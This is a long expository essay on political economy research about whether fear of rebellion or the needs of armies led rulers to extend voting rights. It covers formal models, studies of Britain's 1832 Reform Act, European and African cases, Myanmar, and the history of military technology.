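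Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler takes 3 a year from northerners and gives 1 of it to southerners. Challenging him would cost each group 2. Southerners who do nothing come out 3 ahead this year, because they save the 2 and receive the 1. But if northerners then refuse to help them, the ruler can take 3 a year from the south, starting next year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those losses are worth 27 today. Southerners should therefore join the challenge, even though they profit from the theft.

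People will join in challenging a levy only if they see it as theft. If northerners call it robbery and southerners call it a normal tax, they will not challenge it together, and a clever ruler will look for measures that divide people in this way. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) likewise argues that people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a way of deciding what deserves punishment. A constitution can provide this even if no court can enforce it, because it gives everyone the same list of offences. Weingast applies his theory to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the English Parliament drew up a list of things a king could not lawfully do.

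Rulers can also avoid triggering a revolt. Fearon considers subtle fraud the weak point of his solution, because citizens who receive different signals about the vote count again have trouble coordinating. He observes that elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps too small to justify a revolt, such as banning one opponent, buying one television station or packing an electoral commission. In 2006 he gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example.

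Independent observers can help by giving everyone the same report. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election by the political scientist Susan Hyde, who found that the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less on average at polling stations with observers. This is good evidence that observers reduce fraud, but it does not show that they help people organise resistance. The Malawian judges who annulled the 2019 election may have helped people organise, since both soldiers and protesters learned from the ruling that the result was void.

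In the 2011 version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon adds a ruling faction that controls the army. This faction may prefer to fight after losing an election, and it may not believe a promise from the winners to compensate it for leaving office. It may agree to leave if the party system gives losers a chance to win later, but voters then have less control over their governments.

Fearon supports his emphasis on coordination by noting that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half between 1989 and 1992. Of the 31 countries that became democratic in those years, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He doubts that so many crossed a threshold of income or equality at the same moment, and thinks it more likely that people saw mass opposition succeed abroad and tried it at home. But he does not claim that his models explain this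 spread. Many dictators also lost their foreign backing when the Cold War ended, which could have produced the same cluster.

### Why concede votes instead of promises?

Fearon's model explains how elections can survive once citizens expect one another to defend them, but not why a ruling class would give the vote to people who have never had it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, offer the best-known answer based on fear of revolution.

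In their model a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can revolt, which destroys part of that year's output but gives them a larger share of the country's assets afterwards. They are most tempted during a recession, when there is less output to lose. The elite can try to buy them off with taxes on the rich, but only up to a point, because very high taxes waste more than they raise. The poor will revolt if

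r + R > y + T + E.

A poor person who revolts gets r in the year of the revolution and R, the value to him of all the years after it. If he does not revolt, he gets his ordinary income y, the largest transfer T that the elite can offer this year, and E, the value of later years under the elite.

An invented example shows why E causes the problem. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt only in a crisis, which comes one year in five. A poor family earns 10 a year, and the elite can add at most 6. A revolution would leave the family with 2 this year and 14 in every later year. With δ at 0.9, that is worth 2 + 126 = 128. If the elite pays the full 6, the family has 16 this year. But the elite will pay again only in a crisis, so the family can expect an average of 11.2 in later years. That is worth 16 + 100.8 = 116.8, which is less than 128, so the family revolts.

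The elite would promise the poor 6 every year, which would be worth 160 in all and would easily prevent the revolt if the poor believed it. But they have no reason to, because nothing will make the elite pay once the crisis has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set the taxes themselves, and they keep the vote after the threat of revolt is gone.

A more frequent threat would remove the elite's need to share power. If crises came in nine years out of twenty, the family could expect an average of 12.7 in later years, and the offer would be worth about 130, enough to prevent a revolt without any votes. Acemoglu and Robinson derive the same result from their full model, since an elite that is nearly always afraid of revolt can be trusted to keep paying.

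The elite can also choose repression. In an extension of the model, the rich can hire an army that always prevents revolution, and they do so if the army costs each of them less than democracy would take from them in taxes. If democracy would cost a rich family 54 a year, a fall in the family's yearly cost for soldiers from 60 to 50 would change its choice from democracy to repression. As in Fearon's inequality, the outcome depends on how cheaply the rulers can use force.

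The same calculation explains why inequality has mixed effects on democratization. Modest transfers are enough to prevent a revolt when inequality is low. When it is very high, the rich have so much to lose that they pay for military repression. Acemoglu and Robinson give El Salvador in 1932 and Indonesia in 1965 as examples. Democracy is most likely to emerge when inequality is between these extremes.

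In this model, once the poor have the vote, the rich could escape taxation by seizing power, but they would also suffer from the disruption of a coup, and this protects democracy. A poor majority may keep taxes low during a recession to discourage a coup, so the threat of force can restrain voters as well as rulers. The threat of revolution still makes a coup less worthwhile, because the rich would have to surrender power again in the next crisis. If a cheap and reliable army removed that prospect, the rich would have more reason to attempt a coup.

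Repression also depends on what each side believes about the other's strength. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) imagine three kinds of elite. A tough elite can crush a revolt without losing anything, a flexible one can do so only with some loss, and a weak one cannot do so. If the poor know which kind they face, the tough elite concedes nothing, the flexible one gives the vote only to the middle class, and the weak one gives it to everybody.

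If the poor do not know how strong the elite is, a limited concession is dangerous, because it may look like weakness and start the revolution it was meant to prevent. Rulers may then have to choose between repression and full democracy. The paper suggests that this is why Argentina's elite, facing unrest, extended the vote so widely in 1912. An obvious power imbalance is therefore worse for the poor than a suspected one, because when everyone can see that the elite would win easily, nobody revolts and the elite has no need to concede anything.

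These models make resistance look easier than it is. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution rewards each person who takes part, which removes the coordination problem, and that it always succeeds if enough people join. Fearon objects that they have also not explained elections, since a dictator with the median income would set the same taxes as the voters. *Myanmar 2026* (2021) describes an obstacle on the rulers' side. An opposition that wins power may be unable to convince the old elite that it won't seize their property or put them on trial. Rulers who expect such treatment may hold on to power even when the threat of revolt is strong, and a stronger opposition could make them more afraid to leave.

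### Elections without fear of the people

*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) presents a model in which citizens vote but cannot rebel, and rulers hold elections because they fear one another.

The model has a leader and at least one insider, a member of the ruling group who may attempt a coup. If the coup succeeds, the leader dies, and if it fails, the plotter dies. The leader can share money and jobs, but not status or final authority. Without elections, he must share enough to keep the insider loyal. Suppose that a coup has an even chance of success and that each man has a 10 per cent chance of dying of other causes in any period. By the model's formulas, the leader must then hand over about 31 per cent of the total value of holding office. If he can share less than that, he faces coups.

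Elections give the insider a chance of becoming leader without risking his life. With the same numbers, he will wait his turn without payment as long as the incumbent wins no more than about 91 per cent of the time. Elections can therefore keep the peace within the elite without being very fair.

A leader who loses an election could refuse to leave, and voters could not remove him. But they would conclude from his refusal that he was a tyrant and never vote for him again. An insider who had hoped for a peaceful turn in office could no longer expect one, so he would have more reason to attempt a coup. Bidner and colleagues show that leaders respect a defeat only if ignoring it would expose them to coups. A leader with enough oil money to keep every potential plotter content can safely ignore the result.

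The theory fits some facts that the other theories do not easily explain. Using data on political regimes, Bidner and colleagues find that competitive elections usually appear abruptly when a country leaves autocracy. Inclusion of the wider population at first jumps only about two fifths as much, and takes about 15 years to catch up. After 1945, systems with competitive elections but little inclusion lasted nine years on average, compared with 24 for more representative democracies. Unrest was only slightly more common before democratisation than after it, though the history of particular reforms is a better test of whether rulers feared revolt.

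If this theory is right, the argument's second step may be wrong about whom rulers fear. Elections might continue even if citizens lost all power to resist, because the leader would still have to satisfy members of the elite who could overthrow him. This would refute the strongest version of the claim only if a free society required nothing more than elections. The theory is consistent with a country that changes presidents regularly but imprisons its journalists, because it gives no reason to expect such rulers to allow free speech, obey the courts or consider people outside the elite.

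In this theory, elections also depend on the imbalance of power between the leader and the people immediately around him. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, argues that a state's threats are credible only if they are easy enough to carry out, and that elites who act together can influence how easy that is. They have this influence while the leader needs them to command troops and run ministries. A leader who no longer needed them could ignore an election result as safely as one with unlimited oil money.

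## Have rulers shared power because they feared rebellion?

In the models, fear of revolt can make rulers share power. Testing this against history is harder because nobody can observe what a king feared in 1830. Researchers instead count riots or revolutions, then try to rule out other causes, such as hunger or new ideas, that might have produced both the unrest and the reform. They still miss rulers who shared power out of fear before anyone rioted.

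### Captain Swing and the Reform Act

Some of the most careful work concerns Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Before the Act, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, landowners effectively chose many members of Parliament, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members. The Act moved seats from sparsely populated boroughs to the cities and counties, and raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population.

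In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines and burning haystacks. The unrest spread across southern and eastern England, peaked in November and ended the following spring. Historians call these the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on many of the threatening letters to farmers. The worst of the riots fell between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on a reform bill, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and most Tories opposed.

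In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this timing to test whether riots changed votes. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared this count with the share of seats that reformers won there, allowing for how each place had voted before. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the reformers' share. On average, that share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. From their estimate, Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 points of this rise to the riots. They describe that as about half of the rise, but it is closer to two fifths.

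Riots may have been more common in places already turning towards reform. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they began. A constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks should have affected its vote only through the number of riots nearby, so they used distance (an instrumental variable) to predict riots, then tested whether constituencies with more predicted riots voted more for reform. The estimate rose to about 2.5 points for each riot.

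That figure is hard to accept as it stands. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would imply a gain of 24 points and mean that the reformers were heading for heavy losses without the riots. Distance from Sevenoaks is also largely distance from the south-east of England. When Aidt and Franck controlled for latitude and longitude, walking distance became a weak predictor of riots, though the effect on votes remained statistically significant.

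Their other checks are more convincing. The number of Swing riots near a constituency does not predict how it voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835. If riots had merely been more common in places that favoured reform, their number would probably predict those votes.

It is less clear what the voters feared. The labourers could not have beaten the army, and troops put down the riots under the same Whig government that was proposing reform. The bill also would not give labourers the vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that urban radicals would ally with the rioters, and hoped that limited reform would satisfy the discontented members of the middle class who might lead a revolution. If so, the threat worked even though the state was far stronger than the rioters, which supports the view that a rebellion can deter even if it could not win.

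But riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect on a constituency's vote. Those riots should also have alarmed anyone who feared a national revolution, so some voters may have feared only for their own property. Aidt and Franck's method cannot settle this because it compares constituencies with one another, and so would not detect a fear that all of them shared equally.

Aidt and Franck caution that the election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. The Whig leaders had wanted reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck believe that Parliament would eventually have accepted reform without the riots, but not in 1832.

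### A majority of one

The bill had reached the voters only after surviving a House of Commons vote by 302 to 301 on 22 March 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by Aidt and Franck, examines how 466 English members voted that night. It compares fear of revolution, public opinion and the members' own interests as explanations for their votes. For the first two, Aidt and Franck used petitions to Parliament and a record of 2,726 protests that the researchers Nancy Horn and Charles Tilly had compiled from London periodicals.

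The Swing riots made no difference to these members. Violence in towns did appear to matter. An extra 10,000 participants in a member's county raised the probability that he would support the bill by 24 percentage points, while the same number at peaceful protests about reform raised it by 2.5 points. However, when Aidt and Franck considered violence, peaceful agitation and petitions together, only the last two still had a statistically significant effect. Self-interest also mattered. Members for county seats, where the bill favoured the landowners, were 27 points more likely to support it than other members.

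Aidt and Franck suggest that rural riots influenced voters but not members of Parliament, because many members spent the winter in London and had not seen the riots. They conclude that fear of revolution did less than public opinion to get the bill past this vote.

This conclusion relies on a sharper distinction between fear and public opinion than exists. A politician who sees thousands of people march peacefully for reform learns what they want, but also how many might later turn violent. Some of the measures of unrest are also highly correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Because the majority was one vote, even a minor influence could have decided the result. Aidt and Franck estimate that between eight and eleven more English members would have supported the bill if every county had seen a fairly high level of urban violence (the 75th percentile) instead of a fairly low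 one (the 25th).

The politicians' own words are weak evidence of their motives. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He may have meant it, but it was also a good argument for persuading aristocrats.

Investors had less reason to pretend to be afraid. Aidt and Franck cite work by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that the yield on British government bonds rose before the Act passed and fell immediately afterwards. Lenders demand a higher yield when they see more risk. Dasgupta and Ziblatt take the rise and fall as evidence that investors feared a revolution, though the yield might also have fallen because a long political crisis was over.

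### Revolutions abroad and droughts at home

*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) examines extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938, so it can test whether fear of revolt mattered beyond a single reform. It measures the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries, on the theory that these warned rulers what might happen to them and showed their subjects that revolt was possible. This makes it easier to tell whether the threat led to reform, because a ruler's decisions about the vote are unlikely to have caused a revolution in a neighbouring country.

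Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75 per cent increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. For a country with a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would be a small absolute increase, to just under 7 per cent. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or had similar languages.

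The Danish king may have offered to share power in 1848 because he feared rebellion. Crowds fought troops in Vienna from 13 to 15 March and in Berlin on 18 and 19 March. On 21 March the king offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, believes that the king foresaw the danger and wanted to prevent violence.

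Still, besides frightening people, a foreign revolution may persuade them that their own institutions are unjust. Ideas spread most easily between neighbours who can read each other's newspapers. The same bad harvest or financial crisis can also unsettle several countries at once. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform, which suggests that rulers had reasons to extend the vote besides fear of revolt.

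Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon tested the idea on riots and democratic change in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Riots and reform can have a common cause, and a government that begins to liberalise may encourage riots. They therefore looked at unrest that followed droughts, which neither governments nor their opponents can cause. A drought leaves people with less income to lose by protesting, and it drives some of them into crowded cities. They estimated that drought, through its effect on riots, raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

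This is evidence about riots only if drought did not lead to reform in some other way, and it may have. A drought can reduce the money a ruler has for buying support, or make him more dependent on foreign donors, many of whom were pressing African governments to hold elections in the 1990s. Still, the result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that rulers concede voting rights when hard times make revolt temporarily attractive.

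Roger Congleton, an economist who has studied reforms between 1830 and 1930, doubts that fear of rebellion explains them. He notes that governments nearly always adopted liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. The first point is weak, since a frightened parliament can still follow its own rules, as Britain's did. The failed demonstrations are a better objection, and Aidt and colleagues accept that unrest produces reform only where slower changes, such as industrialisation or rising incomes, have already brought a country close to reform.

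### The peasants who got less

In 1864, three years after the abolition of serfdom, the Russian government under Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies called zemstvos, in which landowners, townspeople and peasant communities had separate allocations of seats. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), the economist Paul Castañeda Dower, the political scientist Evgeny Finkel and colleagues compared the peasants' share of seats in each district with the amount of peasant unrest there in the decade before the reform. Peasants had less representation where unrest had been more frequent, though they should presumably have had more if rulers grant power to restless people.

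This finding fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a constant threat of revolt removes the elite's need to share power. But Dower and colleagues also found that redistribution in later years did not follow the pattern the model implies, so the elite may instead have been unwilling to give an assembly to peasants it considered dangerous.

The records of unrest are incomplete, so Dower and colleagues used the earlier extent of serfdom and religious division to predict where unrest was frequent. Serfdom could also have influenced the allocation of seats directly, by leaving local landowners more powerful. And a seat in a district assembly under a tsar gave much less power than a vote that can remove a government. The study still counts against the view that more unrest always wins more power.

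### Other reasons to share power

Elites may also extend the vote because they expect to benefit. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that a wider electorate makes politicians spend less on favours and more on things everyone can use.

An invented example shows why a privileged voter might want more people to have the vote. Suppose there are 100 voters and the government has 1,000 to spend. It can pay nearly 20 each to 51 of them, or build a sewer worth 12 to every resident. A politician who wants a majority may choose the payments, which are worth more than the sewer to the 51 who receive them but average only 10 across all 100 voters. If 10,000 people can vote, the same money provides only about 0.2 for each member of a majority, so the sewer wins more votes. The original 100 voters then get 12 each instead of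 an average of 10, even though nobody has threatened them.

Lizzeri and Persico applied their theory to nineteenth-century Britain, where it explains why some of the elite might have welcomed reform. It explains the timing less well, since sewers were already useful before the reform of 1832. It also doesn't rule out fear as a motive, because a landowner could want better sewers and still fear rebellion.

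In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found that just over half involved conflict between elites and the mass of the population over the distribution of wealth and power. Fear of the poor does not easily explain the rest, and even where there was such conflict, pressure from below may not always have been decisive.

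In another count, the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo classify 39 of the 80 democratic transitions since 1945 as led by the elite (cited in Fearon and Francois 2026, *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*). In these cases the new democracy began under a constitution that the old regime had written. But this classification doesn't show whether rulers feared rebellion. The elite-led cases include Yugoslavia in 2000, where Milošević left office after mass protests.

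The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that most rulers chose to share power. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), he reviewed democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice, whether from fear of revolution or for another reason, could explain at most a third of them. In about two thirds, rulers made mistakes while trying to keep power. They called elections they expected to win, started wars and lost them, or began small reforms and lost control of them.

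Treisman's count depends on judgements about what rulers intended, and historians may disagree about many of them. If he is roughly right, fear of revolt cannot be the usual origin of democracy. But one of the mistakes he lists is ignoring popular unrest until it brings the government down. In those cases, people's ability to rebel still mattered a great deal, even though the ruler did not fear it enough. If no rebellion could have overthrown the state, he could have ignored the unrest safely.

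### Myanmar's cautious generals

Myanmar's opening in the 2010s looks at first like a case of reform without fear of rebellion. The army had ruled in one form or another since 1962. It announced a plan for "discipline-flourishing democracy" in 2003, held a referendum on its own constitution in 2008, and allowed the opposition National League for Democracy (NLD) to win a national election in 2015. Protests were not growing in 2010 or 2015, and the army had repeatedly shown that it could suppress them.

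Fearon and Francois argue that the generals opened up because sanctions kept foreign money away, the country was increasingly dependent on China, and there was a small but permanent risk of an uprising. The generals remembered the mass protests of 1988 and 2007. According to one story, relatives of the army's leader, Than Shwe, had urged him to democratise as early as 2004 because they feared a violent revolt.

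A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how a small risk of revolt could matter. Suppose the generals get 100 a year from dictatorship but face a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything in an uprising. If they value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, dictatorship is worth about 847 to them. Suppose that opening up would end the risk and, with new aid and trade, raise the total to 150 a year, of which they could keep 90. Opening up would then be worth 900, so they would choose it. Without any risk of revolt, dictatorship would be worth 1,000, and they would keep it.

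The risk of an uprising is not enough by itself to make the generals share power. If opening up brought in no new money and they kept the same share of the old 100, they would have only 60 a year, worth 600, and would prefer to risk an uprising. Fearon and Francois also say that in their own model, the threat of an uprising would never produce a transition without the extra income.

The generals also had to be sure of keeping their share. Their constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, enough to block amendments, and barred the NLD's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency. The NLD avoided this restriction by creating a post above the president for her. Fearon and Francois think the army's real protection was its control of the local administration, the jade trade and the conglomerates through which foreigners invested. The NLD would have had to risk a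 violent confrontation to take these away.

This account is plausible, but there is little evidence about the generals' motives. Fearon and Francois acknowledge that the army is famously secretive and that the full story will probably never be known. They also cannot say how much weight the generals gave to an uprising compared with sanctions or China.

These studies make it likely that fear of revolt has sometimes hastened reform, usually where other pressures already favored it. They do not show that fear is the usual cause of reform. They also mostly examine how people first obtain votes or seats, not why rulers continue to respect those gains.

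Myanmar partly illustrates the second problem. The NLD won again in November 2020 with a larger share of the vote. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested its leaders, claiming election fraud for which it never produced evidence. Protest turned into armed resistance and then civil war. When the army held elections in December 2025 and January 2026, with opposition parties banned, it controlled less than half of the country. The population was evidently able to inflict heavy losses on the generals for seizing power. Either the generals had not believed this, or they thought they would lose more by sharing power.

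## Did weapons decide who held political power in earlier ages?

Myanmar's generals had jets and artillery, while many of the people who took up arms against them in 2021 began with hunting rifles. How much harm citizens can do to a ruler depends partly on which weapons exist and who can afford them. Some historians and sociologists think this has shaped politics for three thousand years, with people gaining rights when armies needed them and losing those rights when armies no longer did. If they are right, a new kind of weapon could undermine a free society without anyone intending it.

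The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the theory its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He held that economic power ultimately derives from "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence" (quoted in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*). His main measure was the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a state uses in war. He expected less inequality where the ratio was high, because rulers then needed the goodwill of many people. Where a few specialists did the fighting, he expected them to become the upper class.

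Two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He expected exceptions to this rule. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

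The American historian Carroll Quigley made a similar distinction in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966) between specialist weapons, which need money and long training, and amateur weapons, which almost anyone can buy and use. He thought nineteenth-century democracy owed much to ordinary men being able to own guns about as good as the government's. His *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, unfinished when he died in 1977, traces the same idea through ancient and medieval history.

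These writers combine two kinds of leverage. Armed people can rebel, and people an army needs can refuse to fight for it. Orwell was mostly thinking of rebellion. Andreski's ratio has more to do with refusal, which can restrain a government even if it owns every gun in the country.

### Charioteers, rowers and knights

Histories of weapons and political power usually begin with the chariot, which Near Eastern armies relied on in the second millennium BC. A chariot needed trained horses, skilled carpenters and a practised crew, so kings and nobles could keep it to themselves. Officials at the palace of Knossos in Crete kept lists of chariots and armour on clay tablets. This fits the theory that weapons decided who held power, but a palace that already controlled the countryside could also have used the wealth it drew from there to acquire chariots. The tablets therefore can't establish whether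 the chariots or the political control came first.

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that horsemen governed the early Greek cities after the kings, and that more people took part in government once heavy infantry became important. Greek cities came to fight mainly with these infantrymen, called hoplites, who were often farmers, bought their own shields and spears, and stood in close ranks. Athens came to depend on triremes, warships with about 170 oarsmen each. A fleet of 200 needed some 34,000 rowers, many of them too poor to buy armour. An anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy still thought it fair that the poor had more say than the rich, because they rowed the ships. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) identifies his text as the earliest known version of the argument that those who fight win political rights.

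The dates support him only partly. Cleisthenes laid the foundations of Athenian democracy in 508 BC, about 25 years before the city built its great fleet, but the reforms that stripped the old aristocratic council of most of its powers came after the fleet. Sparta also fought with hoplites, who ruled over a much larger population of serfs. At the battle of Salamis in 480 BC, the Persian king's subjects rowed triremes against the Athenians but did not gain a vote. The Athenian rowers may have benefited because many of them were already citizens with a right to attend the assembly.

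*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) reports that Andreski also saw mass armies leading to wider rights in China between 480 and 221 BC, when large infantry forces replaced aristocratic charioteers. The kingdom of Qin did reward commoners with land and rank for killing enemies, but it gave them no say in government. It used its conscripts to conquer the other kingdoms, and its king then made himself emperor.

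Medieval Europe seems to fit the theory better. The historian Lynn White estimated that in the eighth century a mounted warrior's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen. A castle let a small garrison hold out against a large crowd. The lords who owned the horses and castles taxed the peasants and judged their disputes. When Swiss foot soldiers learned to beat knights in the fourteenth century, several of their rural cantons went on governing themselves through open-air assemblies.

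England is harder to explain. Its archers used the longbow, which Orwell called a democratic weapon, to beat French knights at Crécy in 1346 and at Agincourt in 1415. Yet the English rebels of 1381 lost, and in 1430 Parliament took the county vote away from everyone whose land was worth less than forty shillings a year.

### Gunpowder and absolute kings

European armies had cannon in the fourteenth century and relied heavily on firearms by the sixteenth, but most European men could not vote until the late nineteenth century or later. The popular account, in which gunpowder ended the power of the knight and brought in the age of the common man, therefore links events that were centuries apart.

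Orwell's rule can explain some of the delay. Early siege guns were expensive and helped kings knock down the castles of rebellious nobles. Orwell dated the democratic age from the flintlock musket, which craftsmen almost anywhere could make, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. But absolute monarchs, whom no parliament could refuse, armed their soldiers with the same musket. Onorato and colleagues count 362,000 men under arms for Louis XIV during the Nine Years' War of 1688 to 1697, whereas his grandfather had needed no more than 55,000 for the campaign he was preparing in 1610. French kings did not summon the Estates General, their national assembly, between 1614 and 1789.

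In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), the political scientist Brian Downing argued that early modern warfare destroyed much of the freedom that existed before it. Medieval Europe had many assemblies, charters and self-governing towns. Rulers who had to force their own people to supply the men and money for large armies, as in Prussia and France, did away with these institutions. The sea protected England and trade made the Dutch rich, so both could fight without such drastic measures and kept constitutional government. Poland's nobles kept their assembly but did not build a modern army, and neighbouring states eventually divided the country among themselves.

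Downing's comparison weakens any theory based on weapons alone, because Prussia and Britain used much the same muskets and cannon. Ticchi and Vindigni reply that it does not contradict their theory, which concerns mass armies, because the armies Downing studied were professional. This is only partly right, since Russia was already conscripting soldiers by 1721 and Prussia by 1740, though the rich could usually avoid service. Those conscripts had fewer political rights than Englishmen who did not serve.

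### How railways made the mass army

Onorato and colleagues have the best data on when armies became large. They recorded the size of the armed forces in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and analysed the 443 cases where they had figures for a country in a year of war. The table gives the averages.

| Century | Average size of forces in war years | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
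| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

The last column is close to Andreski's ratio, and it barely changed for three hundred years. In the last of those centuries, Britain extended the vote three times and France gave it to all adult men. The averages are rough, because small states such as Sweden hired many foreigners in the seventeenth century and the early records come disproportionately from war years. Even so, they make it hard to argue that a rising share of soldiers brought about the first large extensions of the vote in Europe.

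In 1793 France's revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, which made the whole nation liable to serve. Many scholars date the mass army to the Revolution, but Onorato and colleagues find that the *levée* changed less than is commonly thought. The French army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, twice the previous peak of 1747, but that was only 2.7 per cent of the population. By 1797 the share had fallen to 1.4 per cent. Napoleon went back to a form of conscription that let the rich pay for substitutes.

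Before railways, the difficulty of supplying soldiers limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but someone had to carry their food or they had to take it from the surrounding land, and an army of millions would have starved. Railways removed this limit. France first made major use of them in its Italian campaign of 1859. Comparing each country with its own past, Onorato and colleagues estimate that wartime forces were about two million larger after 1859 and included an extra 2.1 per cent of the population. They find no such jump after 1789. In their basic comparison, an extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

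Governments might have built railways because they wanted large armies. According to the researchers, however, states that expected war tended to nationalise their railways, and nationalised networks generally grew more slowly than private ones.

After 1970 the trend reversed. Forces shrank by about 1.2 million, and the share of the population in uniform returned roughly to where it had been before 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to cruise missiles and other ways of striking accurately from a distance. They are less sure of this explanation, and the statistical link with missiles disappears if they leave out both world wars.

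They also find that democracies put an extra 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of their people into the military during wars. Perhaps people fight more willingly for a government they can vote out. If so, mass armies and wide voting rights would tend to appear together even if soldiers had never won any rights by fighting.

### Votes in return for service

Ticchi and Vindigni explain how the need for willing soldiers could lead rulers to grant the vote. A ruling elite conscripts the poor, but it cannot watch every soldier, and men with nothing to gain may not fight hard. The elite can promise to reward them after the war, but it will be tempted to break that promise once it feels safe. Acemoglu and Robinson found the same problem with promises made to prevent a revolution.

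An invented example shows how the size of the foreign threat affects the outcome. Suppose the army will lose unless soldiers expect a reward. The elite can offer them pensions, which would cost it 30 in all, including 15 in the settled years long after the war, or the vote, which would cost it 35 in higher taxes. The chance of another war is 90 per cent just after the peace and 20 per cent in the settled years. Soldiers will not fight again for an elite that has cheated them.

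If the elite would lose 100 from defeat, stopping the pensions in the settled years would save it 15 but expose it to an expected loss of 20, so it will keep paying. The soldiers can see this, so they fight for pensions and never get the vote. If the elite would lose 40 from defeat, the expected loss from stopping the pensions is only 8, so soldiers will not believe a promise of pensions. But the elite would keep a promise to grant the vote straight after the war, since it would lose 35 by keeping the promise and an expected 36 by breaking it. If the elite would lose only 10 from defeat, it would rather lose the war than offer pensions or the vote.

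Ticchi and Vindigni expect democracy when the foreign threat is moderate. They expect a severe threat to lead to welfare without the vote, and a slight threat to lead to neither. They support this with case histories and leave statistical tests to others.

Britain is one of Ticchi and Vindigni's better cases. It mobilised 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13 per cent of its population, and in 1918 Parliament raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. That year, President Woodrow Wilson urged the US Senate to give women the vote because of their part in the war effort. Ticchi and Vindigni also quote the historian Alexander Keyssar, who found that nearly all the major extensions of the vote in American history came during or just after wars.

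The wider European pattern gives their argument less support. They date full universal suffrage in six countries to between 1915 and 1919, but four of these (Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands) were neutral in the First World War. Sweden's parliament agreed to the reform in December 1918, a month after revolution broke out in Germany, so fear of revolt may explain the reform better than a debt to soldiers does.

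American history also shows that people can lose rights they have earned by fighting. After the Civil War, General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", and the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying men the vote because of their race. But by the early twentieth century, the Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men through measures such as poll taxes and literacy tests. Yagil Levy, who studies armies and society, argues that some groups can turn military service into rights more fully than others. Black veterans in the South could turn their service into the vote only while the federal government was willing to enforce that right.

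*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) argues that war can also widen the vote, because poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons and so are readier to vote for a strong military. An elite facing a dangerous rival may therefore gain by giving them the vote. On this account the new voters need not serve in the army, so a country that no longer needed mass armies could still have a military reason to keep its electorate wide.

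### Prussia and other conscript states

Prussia is the obvious problem for the idea that conscription leads to democracy. After Napoleon crushed its army at Jena in 1806, the government abolished serfdom, and an 1814 law made every male subject liable for five years in the standing army and reserve, plus fourteen in the militia. By 1889, united Germany had sickness, accident and old-age insurance. It also had an elected national parliament, but Prussia held much of the power, and in Prussia the votes of the rich counted for far more than those of the poor. The Kaiser promised Prussian electoral reform in 1917, when he needed his subjects to fight a war, but equal voting came only after defeat and revolution.

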